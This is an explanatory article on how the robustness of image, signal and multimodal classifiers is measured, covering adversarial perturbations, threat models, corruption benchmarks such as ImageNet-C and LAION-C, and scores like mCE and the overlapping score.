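# Measuring how robust neural networks are to corruptions and adversarial attacks

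## What it means to measure robustness

The robustness of a neural network is its ability to keep giving correct outputs when its inputs differ from the data its developers used to train and test it. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers run it on many examples and adjust the weights until its outputs match the known answers. Such networks identify objects in photographs and detect heart disorders from electrical recordings. A network that does well on ordinary test data may still fail on a blurred photograph, a recording from another hospital, or an image that someone has altered too slightly for a person to notice, to cause a mistake. Robustness tests measure such failures. Their results depend heavily on which changes the tester tries, and on whether the tester averages over them or searches for the worst one.

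### Classifiers and clean accuracy

Most of this research concerns classifiers, which take an input and return one label from a fixed list. An image input is a list of numbers. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 in total. Developers fit the model's weights on a training set, a collection of inputs with known labels, and then test it on a test set that they kept out of training. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. The training and test sets normally come from the same source, so clean accuracy is good evidence of how the model will perform on further inputs from that source, but weak evidence about any others.

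Robustness studies often use two image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10, which Krizhevsky describes in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, has 60,000 pictures of the small size just mentioned, in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. It has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, with 1,000 test images per class. ImageNet is much larger and harder. The version that researchers generally use comes from a yearly competition, which Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) document in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. It has 1,000 classes, 120 of them dog breeds, with 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The organisers gathered candidate pictures from Flickr and other search engines and paid online workers to vote on whether each one showed the right object. They checked 1,500 of the test images themselves and found five wrong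 labels. They kept the test labels secret, so robustness studies usually score models on the validation images.

### Corruption, natural shift and attack

A synthetic corruption is a programmed change to an image, such as blur or noise, made without reference to the model under test. For example, a tester can take a photograph of a dog that a classifier labels correctly and add random speckle to imitate poor light. The tester can apply the speckle at several preset strengths, called severity levels.

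Sensor signals have their own corruptions. An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through several channels, called leads. *Robustness of convolutional neural networks to physiological electrocardiogram noise* points out that noise in the recording is an established cause of error for both clinicians and software. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on a clinical ECG classifier, simulates particular faults in the recording chain. Random noise with a standard deviation 0.2 times that of each lead represents bad electrode contact. A slow wave that completes two cycles in the ten-second recording represents the patient's breathing. Another test masks some of the leads.

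A natural distribution shift is a difference between training and test data that comes from how people collected the data, such as using different photographers, rooms or cameras, rather than from simulation. A well-known example is ImageNetV2, a second test set that researchers built by repeating the original ImageNet procedure. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) found that all 78 ordinary ImageNet models they plotted were less accurate on the new set than on the old. For ECGs, the corresponding test is to train a model on one collection of recordings and score it, without further training, on another.

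An adversarial perturbation is a small change computed to make a particular model fail. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the label that GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time, gave to an ImageNet photograph. They did so by moving each pixel value by 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. An attacker can alter an ECG in the same way. *CPR* (2025) reports an ECG test that combined an attack with an unfamiliar dataset. It measured performance by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. A standard model scored 0.392, and a model designed for robustness scored only 0.437.

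Research on attacks came first. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology report from the US standards agency NIST, traces attacks on spam filters back to 2004. The current wave began when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They altered pictures of various objects so slightly that a person could hardly see the change, and a network then labelled them all "ostrich". On handwritten digits, their computed changes reduced accuracy to 0%. Accuracy was still 51% under much larger random noise that made the digits barely readable. A group led by Battista Biggio independently found a similar method the same year.

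Standard corruption tests for images followed with *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). Hendrycks and Dietterich observed that many papers had come to use "robustness" to mean only adversarial robustness, although speech researchers had long cared more about street noise and background chatter. In response, they created ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet pictures with simulated noise, blur, weather and digital damage.

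Researchers still disagree about what counts as "natural" robustness. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on robustness standards under the European Union's AI Act, says the literature commonly recognises two kinds of robustness, adversarial and natural, and places noise under "natural". Taori and colleagues instead class both noise and attacks as synthetic, because both modify existing images, and reserve "natural" for unmodified images. The second usage is clearer for measurement because a programmer can set the exact strength of simulated noise but can't do the same for a new collection of photographs.

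### Average case, worst case and proof

Once a tester has fixed a set of allowed changes, there are three different things to ask. How often is the model right when the change comes at random from the set? How often is it right after an attacker has searched the set for the most damaging change? And does the set contain any damaging change at all? In symbols, for a classifier f, an input x with true label y, a corruption c and a perturbation δ of size at most ε:

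- average-case accuracy = P( f(c(x)) = y ), with c drawn at random from the corruptions
- robust accuracy = P( f(x + δ) = y for every δ of size at most ε )

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) explain in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a few hundred or a few thousand random samples are often enough to estimate the average. But random sampling can easily miss rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. Testers also cannot try every perturbation of an image with 3,072 values, so they run attacks, which are procedures that search for a harmful δ. An attack that finds one has shown a failure, but an attack may also find nothing because it searched badly.

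If a model classifies 95 of 100 images correctly and an attack breaks 40 of those, its robust accuracy is at most 55%. A better attack might lower that figure, so testers run several attacks on the same images, often with a standard package called AutoAttack. Suppose a mathematical proof, or certificate, then shows that no allowed perturbation can break 30 of the remaining 55 images. The true robust accuracy is between 30% and 55%, because the other 25 images have been neither broken nor certified.

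Worst-case changes to an input can affect a model far more than random changes of the same size, and Goodfellow and colleagues gave a simple reason. Consider a model that multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who can move each value by ε will raise it where the weight is positive and lower it where the weight is negative, so every change pushes the total in the same direction. If the weights have average magnitude m, the total moves by ε·m·n. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and with weights of equal magnitude they typically shift the total by only ε·m·√n. For a CIFAR-10 image, n is 3,072 and its square root is about 55, so the attacker's change has roughly 55 times the effect of the random one.

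The authors argued that deep networks, though not linear sums, behave enough like them for the same thing to happen, and one of their experiments fits this well. A network for handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of adversarial inputs. Training it with random noise of the same size lowered the error only to 86.2%, while training on adversarial inputs lowered it to 17.9%.

The strength of the change matters as much as how the tester picks it, because enough random noise can reduce accuracy as much as an attack. *When Certificates Fail* (2026) tested classifiers of brain signals from nine people and found that strong sensor noise and lost channels reduced accuracy about as much as computed attacks did.

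Proving that no disturbance of a given type and strength can change a classifier's output is a much stricter test than measuring its accuracy under random noise, as two studies of sensor signals illustrate. Both report noise as a signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the power of the signal with that of the disturbance in decibels (dB); every 10 dB is a factor of ten. *Deep Learning-Based Detection of Electrical Faults and Power Quality Disturbances* (2026) added random noise to recordings from aircraft power systems. Accuracy was 92.74% at 5 dB and 71.26% at 0 dB, where the noise is as powerful as the signal. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) tried to prove that disturbances could not change the output of a different time-series classifier. For most types of disturbance, this property always failed once the ratio fell below 35 dB, a level at which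 the signal is still about 3,000 times as powerful as the disturbance. The two classifiers do different jobs, so the figures are not a controlled comparison.

### Norms, budgets and threat models

"Small" needs a definition before anyone can test for it. A norm is a rule for measuring the size of a change, and the perturbation budget ε is the largest size allowed. Three norms are common:

- ℓ∞ (the max norm) is the largest change to any single value.
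- ℓ2 is the ordinary straight-line distance: the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- ℓ0 is the number of values, or for images often the number of pixels, that change at all.

The ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ0 norms can disagree about which of two changes is bigger. Most image files store each colour value as one of 256 levels, so on a scale from 0 to 1 the smallest step is 1/255. Shifting every value in a CIFAR-10 image by four steps gives an ℓ∞ size of 4/255, or about 0.016, an ℓ2 size of 0.87 and an ℓ0 size of 1,024 pixels, which is the whole image. Turning one black pixel white gives an ℓ∞ size of 1, the largest possible, an ℓ2 size of 1.73 and an ℓ0 size of one pixel. A model that resists the first kind of change may well fail on the second, so a figure for robust accuracy is meaningful only when reported with the norm and the budget.

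These norms are convenient stand-ins for what real attackers do. Someone disguising malware does not care how many bytes change as long as the program still runs. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm-bounded attacks match real threats poorly, but defend them by arguing that a model that fails even this restricted test will almost certainly fail against a more realistic attacker. Passing the test does not show that a model would withstand such an attacker.

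The budget is one part of a threat model, the stated assumptions about what an attacker knows, may change and wants. An attacker may want any wrong label or a specific one, such as "harmless" for a malicious file. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and design, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works and can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. In gray-box attacks, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the design of the network but not its weights.

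Evaluators usually prefer white-box tests, even though the black-box setting is closer to most real attacks. They follow a principle from cryptography that a defence should not depend on keeping its method secret. A model that truly withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one with less.

A threat model also makes a claim of robustness falsifiable. If developers claim robustness to changes of ℓ2 size up to 1.5, a successful attack of size 1.4 refutes the claim, but an attack under some other norm does not. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, concludes that success rates from different threat models are not directly comparable. A sticker that makes a robot fail at its task and a hidden trigger planted during training pose different risks, even if both work 80% of the time.

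### Three basic scores

For corruptions, the simplest score is corrupted accuracy, A_corrupted: the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the corruption. Two further scores compare it with clean accuracy, A_clean. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, use the ratio

R = A_corrupted / A_clean,

where 1 means that the corruption did no harm. The same three researchers use the drop, A_clean − A_corrupted, in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021), because that is how industry generally estimates robustness. For the drop, lower is better.

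Here are two invented models under the same corruption:

| | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Ratio R | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 63% | 0.70 | 27 points |
| Model B | 60% | 45% | 0.75 | 15 points |

Model A is the better choice, even though model B has the better ratio and the smaller drop, because model A is right more often on clean inputs, on corrupted inputs, and therefore on any mixture of the two. The ratio and the drop measure how much accuracy a model loses relative to its own clean accuracy, and a model with low clean accuracy has less to lose. For example, a program that answers "cat" to every CIFAR-10 image scores 10% with or without corruption, which gives it a perfect ratio of 1 and a drop of zero.

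For this reason, Laugros and colleagues compare drops only between models with similar clean accuracies. Taori and colleagues make the opposite point with two other models, one that falls from 80% to 75% and one that falls from 90% to 76%. The second is one point more accurate on the shifted data, but it lost 14 points while the first lost 5, so they would call the first more robust. This is consistent with preferring model A. Someone choosing a model to deploy wants the one that makes the fewest mistakes, while a researcher who wants to know whether a training method protects against corruption has to separate that protection from a general gain in accuracy.

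The ratio and the drop can also rank models differently. A model that falls from 90% to 72% has a better ratio than model B, which falls from 60% to 45% (0.80 against 0.75), but a larger drop (18 points against 15).

Real models differ by more than these examples suggest. *A Standardized Framework for Machine Learning in Power System Protection* (2026) compared methods for classifying faults on a power grid. Under strong noise, the F1 score of one method based on decision trees fell from 0.74 to 0.27, a ratio of 0.36. A small neural network scored above 0.95 under every disturbance in the test. The robustness ranking of the methods changed when the task was to locate the fault instead of classifying it, so a ratio from one task is a poor guide to robustness on another. A ratio is even less useful when published without the accuracies behind it, because a fall from 60% to 45% and a fall from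 96% to 72% both give 0.75.

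## Image tests with simulated corruptions

ImageNet-C is the best-known test of how robust image classifiers are to simulated corruptions, and most later tests follow its design. Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 corruptions at five severity levels to each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, which produced 75 corrupted copies of each image, or 3.75 million in total. They made a CIFAR-10 version in the same way.

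### How ImageNet-C works

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* sorts the 15 corruptions into four groups:

- **Noise:** Gaussian noise (the grain of a photograph taken in poor light), shot noise (which arises because light reaches a sensor in separate particles) and impulse noise (stray coloured pixels, such as bit errors produce).
- **Blur:** defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
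- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog and brightness.
- **Digital:** contrast, elastic distortion (which stretches or squeezes small regions), pixelation and JPEG compression.

Corruptions with a random element are generated separately for each image, so every foggy picture has a different fog cloud. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved all the images as lightly compressed JPEG files, so images with other corruptions, such as noise, also have a little compression damage.

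Developers may not train on the benchmark's test corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure how a network handles corruptions they did not foresee. Testing a network on fog gives little evidence of that if it was trained on fog. Earlier studies had found that training on one kind of blur did not protect a network against other kinds. Developers may train on different distortions, such as uniform noise, and may crop and mirror images as usual. They can tune their methods on four extra corruptions, one per group: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and colour saturation.

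### Corruption error

ImageNet-C scores count errors instead of correct answers. Let E(s, c) be the share of images that a model misclassifies under corruption c at severity s. The corruption error, CE, adds up the errors over the five severities and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012:

CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] / [E_AlexNet(1, c) + … + E_AlexNet(5, c)]

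Suppose a model's error rates under fog are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, which sum to 2.0, and AlexNet's are 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, which sum to 3.5. The model's corruption error for fog is 2.0/3.5, or 57%. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 corruption errors. A lower mCE is better, and a model worse than AlexNet scores above 100%.

Dividing by AlexNet's errors adjusts for difficulty. AlexNet misclassified 56.5% of images with altered brightness but 92.3% of those with impulse noise. Reducing the error rate by one percentage point therefore lowers the corruption error by about 1.8 points for brightness but only 1.1 points for impulse noise, so progress on the easier corruptions counts for more. The mCE also differs from the share of images that a model misclassifies. ResNet-50, a standard network of the late 2010s, had an mCE of 76.7%, but its published scores imply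 that it misclassified about 61% of the corrupted images.

The relative corruption error instead compares how much accuracy each model loses, by subtracting the model's clean error at every severity level before dividing. If the model in the example has a clean error of 0.10, the top of the fraction becomes 2.0 − 5 × 0.10 = 1.5. AlexNet's clean error was 0.435, so the bottom becomes 3.5 − 5 × 0.435 = 1.325. The relative corruption error is therefore 113%. Fog reduces this model's accuracy more than it reduces AlexNet's, even though the model makes far fewer mistakes in fog.

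### Flip rate and the original findings

A companion test, ImageNet-P, measures whether a model's prediction stays the same while an image changes very slightly. Its images come in short sequences of more than 30 frames. In one, the picture slides sideways by one pixel per frame; in others it tilts, brightens or gathers snow. The flip probability is the share of neighbouring frame pairs in which the predicted label changes. Noise frames have no natural order, so each is compared with the clean first frame instead. The flip rate is a model's flip probability divided by AlexNet's. For example, when an image gradually changed scale, the network ResNet-18 changed its prediction at 15.6% of steps and AlexNet at 23.5%, so ResNet-18's flip rate was 66%. The calculation doesn't use the true label, so the program that always answers "cat" would again get a perfect flip rate of zero.

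Hendrycks and Dietterich tested networks that had seen only clean ImageNet images in training:

| | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE | Mean flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9% | 122.9% | 66.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7% | 103.9% | 72.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% | 58.0% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2% | 80.1% | 43.2% |

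From AlexNet to ResNet-50, the clean error almost halved and the mCE fell by 23 points, but the relative mCE rose slightly. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that several years of better network designs had made classifiers more accurate but not more robust. Larger networks such as ResNeXt-101 were the exception. ResNet-18 did better than VGG-19 on corrupted images, but VGG-19's predictions were more stable.

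Some obvious remedies failed. For example, denoising images before classifying them raised ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7% to 82.1%, probably because it also removed fine detail from images that had no noise. Denoising might have looked useful in a test that included only noise.

### Later versions: ImageNet-C-bar, ImageNet-3DCC and COCO-C

The rule against training on the test corruptions still allows training on similar ones. Developers often train on artificially altered images, and these alterations can resemble the test corruptions. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie found in 2021 that this resemblance explained the success of some training methods on ImageNet-C, as Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) recount in *LAION-C*. ImageNet-C-bar checks for this problem with corruptions deliberately chosen to be unlike the original 15. ImageNet-3DCC uses the three-dimensional layout of a scene, so fog can thicken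 with distance and blur can depend on how far away an object is.

*Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports mCE on all three sets for networks trained in different ways. AugMix blends several altered copies of an image, TrivialAugment applies one random alteration, and Mixup blends two different images and their labels.

| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | ImageNet-3DCC |
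|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 79.4% | 73.2% |
| AugMix | 72.8% | 74.8% | 70.3% |
| TrivialAugment | 70.3% | 75.5% | 67.5% |
| Mixup | 71.7% | 71.4% | 70.1% |

TrivialAugment comes first on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-3DCC, but Mixup beats it by four points on ImageNet-C-bar. Yang and colleagues' method, which favours the parts of a network whose internal signals change least under corruption, also gives results that vary by benchmark. Adding it to AugMix lowered the mCE on ImageNet-C from 72.8% to 68.1% but raised it slightly on ImageNet-C-bar, from 74.8% to 75.4%, so testing on ImageNet-C alone would have suggested a general improvement.

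COCO-C extends the test to object detection, in which a model has to find each object in an image and draw a box around it. It applies the same 15 corruptions to COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, using code slightly modified to handle greyscale images and images of any size. The score is average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100 and depends on finding the objects, labelling them and placing the boxes well. MMDetection's *Corruption Benchmarking*, a guide to a software library, lists results for older detectors. Five detectors of different designs, all using ResNet-50 to process the image, kept between 49.7% and 50.2% of their AP on uncorrupted images. One of them, Faster R-CNN, kept 56.6% with a much larger image network. In these older detectors, robustness seems to have depended more on the image network than on the rest of the design.

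Elastic distortion also makes object detectors harder to score accurately, because it moves parts of the image while the ground-truth boxes stay where they were. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* that some of the measured drop in performance therefore comes from this mismatch rather than from the detector failing.

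### Why web-scale training data undermines the test

ImageNet-C was designed for networks that learn from ImageNet's fairly clean photographs. Many newer models learn from huge collections of web images, such as LAION, and the web is full of blurred, grainy, snowy and heavily compressed pictures. Li and colleagues searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found similar images. Developers who train on such data cannot follow the rule against training on the test corruptions, even if they never use ImageNet-C itself.

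One of these models may score well on ImageNet-C because it can handle unfamiliar corruptions, or only because its training data included many images with ordinary ones. The difference hardly matters to someone who wants to run the model on blurry security footage, since the score still measures how well it classifies blurry images. But it matters a lot for predicting how the model will perform on a kind of corruption that nobody has tested.

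The scores have also begun to saturate, bunching near the top and no longer distinguishing good models from better ones. When Li and colleagues reduced ImageNet-C to 16 broad classes, strong models' accuracy levelled off.

### LAION-C

LAION-C replaces realistic damage with six distortions so artificial that even a web-scale collection should contain few examples:

- **Mosaic** replaces each tile of the picture with another photograph of a similar colour.
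- **Glitched** shifts blocks of the picture sideways and pulls the colour channels apart.
- **Vertical Lines** redraws the picture in short, roughly vertical strokes.
- **Geometric Shapes** covers it with up to 1,000 circles, stars and other figures.
- **Stickers** pastes on up to 1,200 small patches from other photographs.
- **Luminance Checkerboard** lightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid.

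Li and colleagues combined 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as dog, boat and chair, and chose 273 images for each. They applied six distortions at five levels each, producing 131,040 test images. They tested 58 vision models and, on a sample of 48,000 images, two general-purpose chatbots that accept pictures.

The LAION-C paper checked that its distortions were unfamiliar by computing the Fréchet inception distance (FID) from LAION to both LAION-C and ImageNet-C. FID uses a neural network to turn each image into a list of features, then compares the averages and spread of those features in two collections. The distance was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. These values depend on the network that extracts the features, which here was trained in the style of CLIP, a model that learned from web images and their captions. The results support the claim that LAION-C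 is further from web data, but they cannot prove that LAION contains nothing like it.

A distortion could also be hard because it destroys the information needed to identify the object. To test this, Li and colleagues trained one large model on more than 336,000 images with the LAION-C distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on Mosaic and from 51.2% to 93.6% on Vertical Lines, so most of the images must still contain that information. At the strongest level of Mosaic, though, the trained model reached only 47.7%.

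The human comparison used 19 students, who classified 11,400 images in a darkened room. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The highest published score of any vision model on each distortion compares with theirs as follows:

| | Average person | Best person | Best vision model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% |
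| Vertical Lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% |
| Geometric Shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% |

The best model averaged 67.5% over all six, compared with 55.2% for the best human result and 47.0% for the average person. ResNet-50 averaged 19.9%. The two chatbots, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, averaged 54.1% and 50.2%, but both date from 2024 and their developers have long since replaced them.

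These results are good evidence that large models can handle some damage they have rarely or never seen, but weaker evidence that models see better than people. Each student saw only two distortions, so about six people saw each one, and they had to answer quickly. At the strongest level, the stickers covered about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that some models guessed from the background. Models and people also tended to fail on different images. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means mistakes on exactly the same images, they scored between 0.15 and 0.45.

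LAION-C separates models that score similarly on ImageNet-C. Across nine models trained on LAION, accuracy on LAION-C had a standard deviation of about 27 points, compared with about 10 points on other common benchmarks. The two tests mostly rank models in the same order, but for 40 strong models their rank correlation was 0.66, so they order roughly one pair in six differently. LAION-C is less realistic than ImageNet-C, because no ordinary camera fault turns a picture of a dog into a mosaic of other photographs.

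### Multimodal models in 2026

Most recent corruption tests concern multimodal models, which take a picture and a written question and answer in words. These tests rarely report mCE, and they use different questions and corruptions, so their scores cannot be compared with those from ImageNet-C.

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026), the broadest of these tests, evaluates 11 open models on 133 corrupted settings. On MMBench, a set of questions that mostly require looking at the picture, a strong change in brightness lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on average, while a mild, hard-to-notice frosted-glass blur lowered it by 8.1 points. Crude enlargement and elastic distortion did the most harm, with losses of up to 34 points. Saxena and colleagues describe the models as good at recognizing what an image means but fragile when its spatial structure is disturbed.

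The questions were also asked without pictures. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 90.2% on MMBench with clean pictures and 42.0% with none, so the pictures added 48.2 points. The worst corruption lowered its score by 30.2 points, or 63% of that benefit. On MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions, a smaller model in the same family scored 31.5% with pictures and 24.4% without, so even a corruption that erased the picture completely would lower its score by only about seven points. A small drop on such a test can mean that the model hardly used the picture.

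Larger commercial models lose little accuracy when noise is added to images. Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Parrots*, asked ten of them questions about geometry and physics in computer-drawn scenes and added Gaussian noise at three strengths. At the strongest, Gemini 3.8 Flash lost 0.1 points, GPT-5.6 Sol 1.1 and Claude Opus 5 6.1, the largest loss of the ten. Some of the weaker models scored not far above what they would have scored by always giving the most common answer, so they had little accuracy to lose. Very strong noise does lower accuracy. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026), a version of the GLM-5.3 language model with an added image component lost nothing on a sample of MMMU-Pro questions at a noise level of 0.10, but lost 19 points at ten times that level.

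Blur does more harm when a task depends on small details. *Towards Generalizable Visually Grounded Exploration of Household Devices* (2026) tests whether models can operate appliances from pictures of them. Gemini-3-Flash succeeded in 55.0% of tasks with clear images, 51.1% with heavy compression and 38.5% with strong blur, which hides icons and the edges of buttons. Together, these tests suggest that leading models now handle ordinary noise well but still struggle when images lose fine detail or spatial structure.

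### Why equal severity levels are not equally hard

The gap between mild glass blur and strong brightness changes illustrates a problem with every benchmark of this kind. Each severity level is defined only by settings such as blur width or the amount of noise, so level 3 of one corruption is not necessarily comparable to level 3 of another.

Becker and colleagues measured how much each ImageNet-C level actually changes a picture. One of their measures, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), compares the two images pixel by pixel:

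PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(MAX² / MSE)

Here MAX is the largest possible pixel value and MSE is the average squared difference between the clean and the damaged image. A lower PSNR means more damage. From level 1 to level 5, PSNR fell from 22.3 to 10.6 dB for Gaussian noise, but only from 28.1 to 24.4 dB for JPEG compression. By this measure, JPEG compression at level 5 does less damage than Gaussian noise at level 1.

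Some levels are out of order. Elastic distortion had a PSNR of 14.4 dB at level 1 and 18.2 dB at level 5, so the supposedly mildest version changed the pixels more than the strongest. Level 1 also changed the images' appearance slightly more than level 5 as measured by LPIPS, which uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look.

The measures can also disagree. Light fog scores worse than light noise on PSNR, because it changes almost every pixel, but better on LPIPS, because it leaves shapes intact. Becker and colleagues therefore keep the existing levels and publish the measured strengths beside them. They also label each corruption by its cause (the environment, the camera, image processing or transmission) and by its visible effect. Poor focus, camera movement and smoothing by a phone's software all look like blur, but a model that handles one may fail on another.

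Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, tried to make six simulated camera and transmission faults, including dead pixels and missing rows, do roughly the same measured damage at each level. Before testing any model, they adjusted the settings on 500 images per dataset, aiming for a PSNR of about 25 dB at level 1 and 12 to 14 dB at level 5. They then ran these faults alongside four ImageNet-C corruptions. The table gives some level 5 results for one of their ImageNet classifiers, which was 70% accurate on clean images. SSIM measures structural similarity, and identical images score 1.

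| Level 5 corruption | PSNR | SSIM | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 13.4 dB | 0.17 | 5% |
| Random dead pixels | 12.8 dB | 0.30 | 23% |
| JPEG compression | 24.7 dB | 0.71 | 24% |
| Fog | 12.2 dB | 0.47 | 28% |
| Large masked patches | 11.8 dB | 0.67 | 47% |

Compression damaged the images less than masking by both image measures, yet the classifier was only about half as accurate on compressed images as on masked ones. This is probably because masking a patch leaves the rest of the picture untouched, whereas heavy compression degrades all of it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that levels are comparable within one type of corruption, but that the same level is not necessarily equally difficult across types.

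Designers can instead set levels by how well people or models perform. For LAION-C, Li and colleagues chose the top levels so that either people or a particular vision model would do no better than chance. This guarantees a hard test, but its difficulty depends on the chosen observer, just as mCE depends on AlexNet. Some researchers drop the most severe levels. *SwordBench* (2026), for example, leaves out level 5 of ImageNet-C because the damage often hides the object. Leaving out a level can change a model's average considerably, so a corruption score is hard to interpret without the accuracy for each corruption at each level.

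## Choosing corruptions that do not overlap

If a benchmark includes several similar corruptions, together they get extra weight in its average score. Suppose a benchmark averages accuracy over four kinds of blur and one change in brightness. A training method that makes a model 10 points more accurate on every blur raises the average by 8 points, while one that makes it 10 points more accurate under changed brightness raises the average by only 2. The first method looks four times as good, although nobody decided that blur matters four times as much.

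Two corruptions overlap when models that are robust to one tend to be robust to the other. It's hard to tell from their names whether two corruptions overlap. An experiment cited by Laugros and colleagues found that training on camera-shake blur helped with defocus blur, and vice versa, but the studies of blur behind ImageNet-C's training rule did not find this. Laugros and colleagues proposed a score that measures overlap directly.

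### How the overlapping score works

The method is to train a model on one corruption and measure how much more robust it becomes to another. To compare corruptions c1 and c2, a tester trains three models with the same design and settings. The standard model is trained only on clean images, while model 1 is also trained on images with c1 and model 2 on images with c2. The tester then runs all three on a clean test set and on a copy of it with each corruption, and divides each model's accuracy on each corrupted copy by its clean accuracy to get the ratio R.

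Let R(1, c2) be the ratio for model 1 under corruption c2, and R(S, c2) the ratio for the standard model. Training on c1 has then improved robustness to c2 by

R(1, c2) − R(S, c2).

This gain is hard to interpret alone. A gain of 0.20 is large if training on c2 itself would have added 0.25, and modest if it would have added 0.80. Laugros and colleagues therefore divide by the gain from training on c2 itself, which is R(2, c2) − R(S, c2). The result is the fraction of the direct benefit that a model gets from training on the other corruption. They calculate the same fraction in the opposite direction, average the two, and replace any negative result with zero:

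O(c1, c2) = max{ 0, ½ × [ (R(1, c2) − R(S, c2)) / (R(2, c2) − R(S, c2)) + (R(2, c1) − R(S, c1)) / (R(1, c1) − R(S, c1)) ] }

Here is an example with invented ratios:

| | Ratio under c1 | Ratio under c2 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Model 1 (trained with c1) | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Model 2 (trained with c2) | 0.60 | 0.90 |

Training on c1 raises the ratio under c2 from 0.50 to 0.70, a gain of 0.20. Training on c2 raises it by 0.40, so the first fraction is 0.20/0.40 = 0.5. Training on c2 raises the ratio under c1 by 0.20, while training on c1 raises it by 0.50, so the second fraction is 0.20/0.50 = 0.4. The overlap is the average of the two fractions, 0.45.

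If c1 and c2 are the same corruption, both fractions are 1 and so is the score. If training on either one does not improve robustness to the other, the score is 0. Scores above 1 are possible because training on c1 could improve robustness to c2 more than training on c2 does.

Averaging also hides any difference between the two directions. Fractions of 0.9 and 0 mean that only one of the corruptions helps with the other, but they give the same score of 0.45 as the example. The cut-off at zero applies to the average, so fractions of 0.5 and −0.5 give a score of 0, the same as two corruptions with no effect on each other.

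### Overlap within ImageNet-C

Laugros and colleagues calculated the score for every pair of the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions. They used ImageNet-100, a subset with every tenth ImageNet class, and trained each model for 40 passes through the data. For the corruption-trained models, they corrupted half of the images in each batch. They repeated the analysis with two network designs, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, and got very similar scores.

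The three kinds of noise overlapped strongly, so a model that handles one will probably handle the others. The noises, blurs, pixelation and JPEG compression, which all damage texture by altering the fine detail in an image, also overlapped substantially with one another.

Laugros and colleagues call ImageNet-C unbalanced because this overlap makes a model's average score reflect its robustness to some corruptions more than others. To find the most influential corruptions, they averaged each one's overlap with the rest. The eight most influential were the three noises, the four blurs and pixelation. The other seven were snow, frost, fog, brightness, contrast, elastic distortion and JPEG compression.

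They then checked whether AugMix and three other training methods that do well on ImageNet-C had improved robustness to both groups equally. SIN+IN adds training images restyled to look like paintings. ANT trains the classifier against noise that a second network learns to make harmful. DeepAugment passes images through image-processing networks with deliberately altered weights. The table gives corruption errors as percentages of AlexNet's, so lower is better. Its last two columns cover corruptions outside ImageNet-C.

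| | Eight overlapping corruptions | Other seven | Border | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 81 | 73 | 53 | 63 |
| SIN+IN | 71 | 68 | 56 | 69 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 | 50 | 63 |
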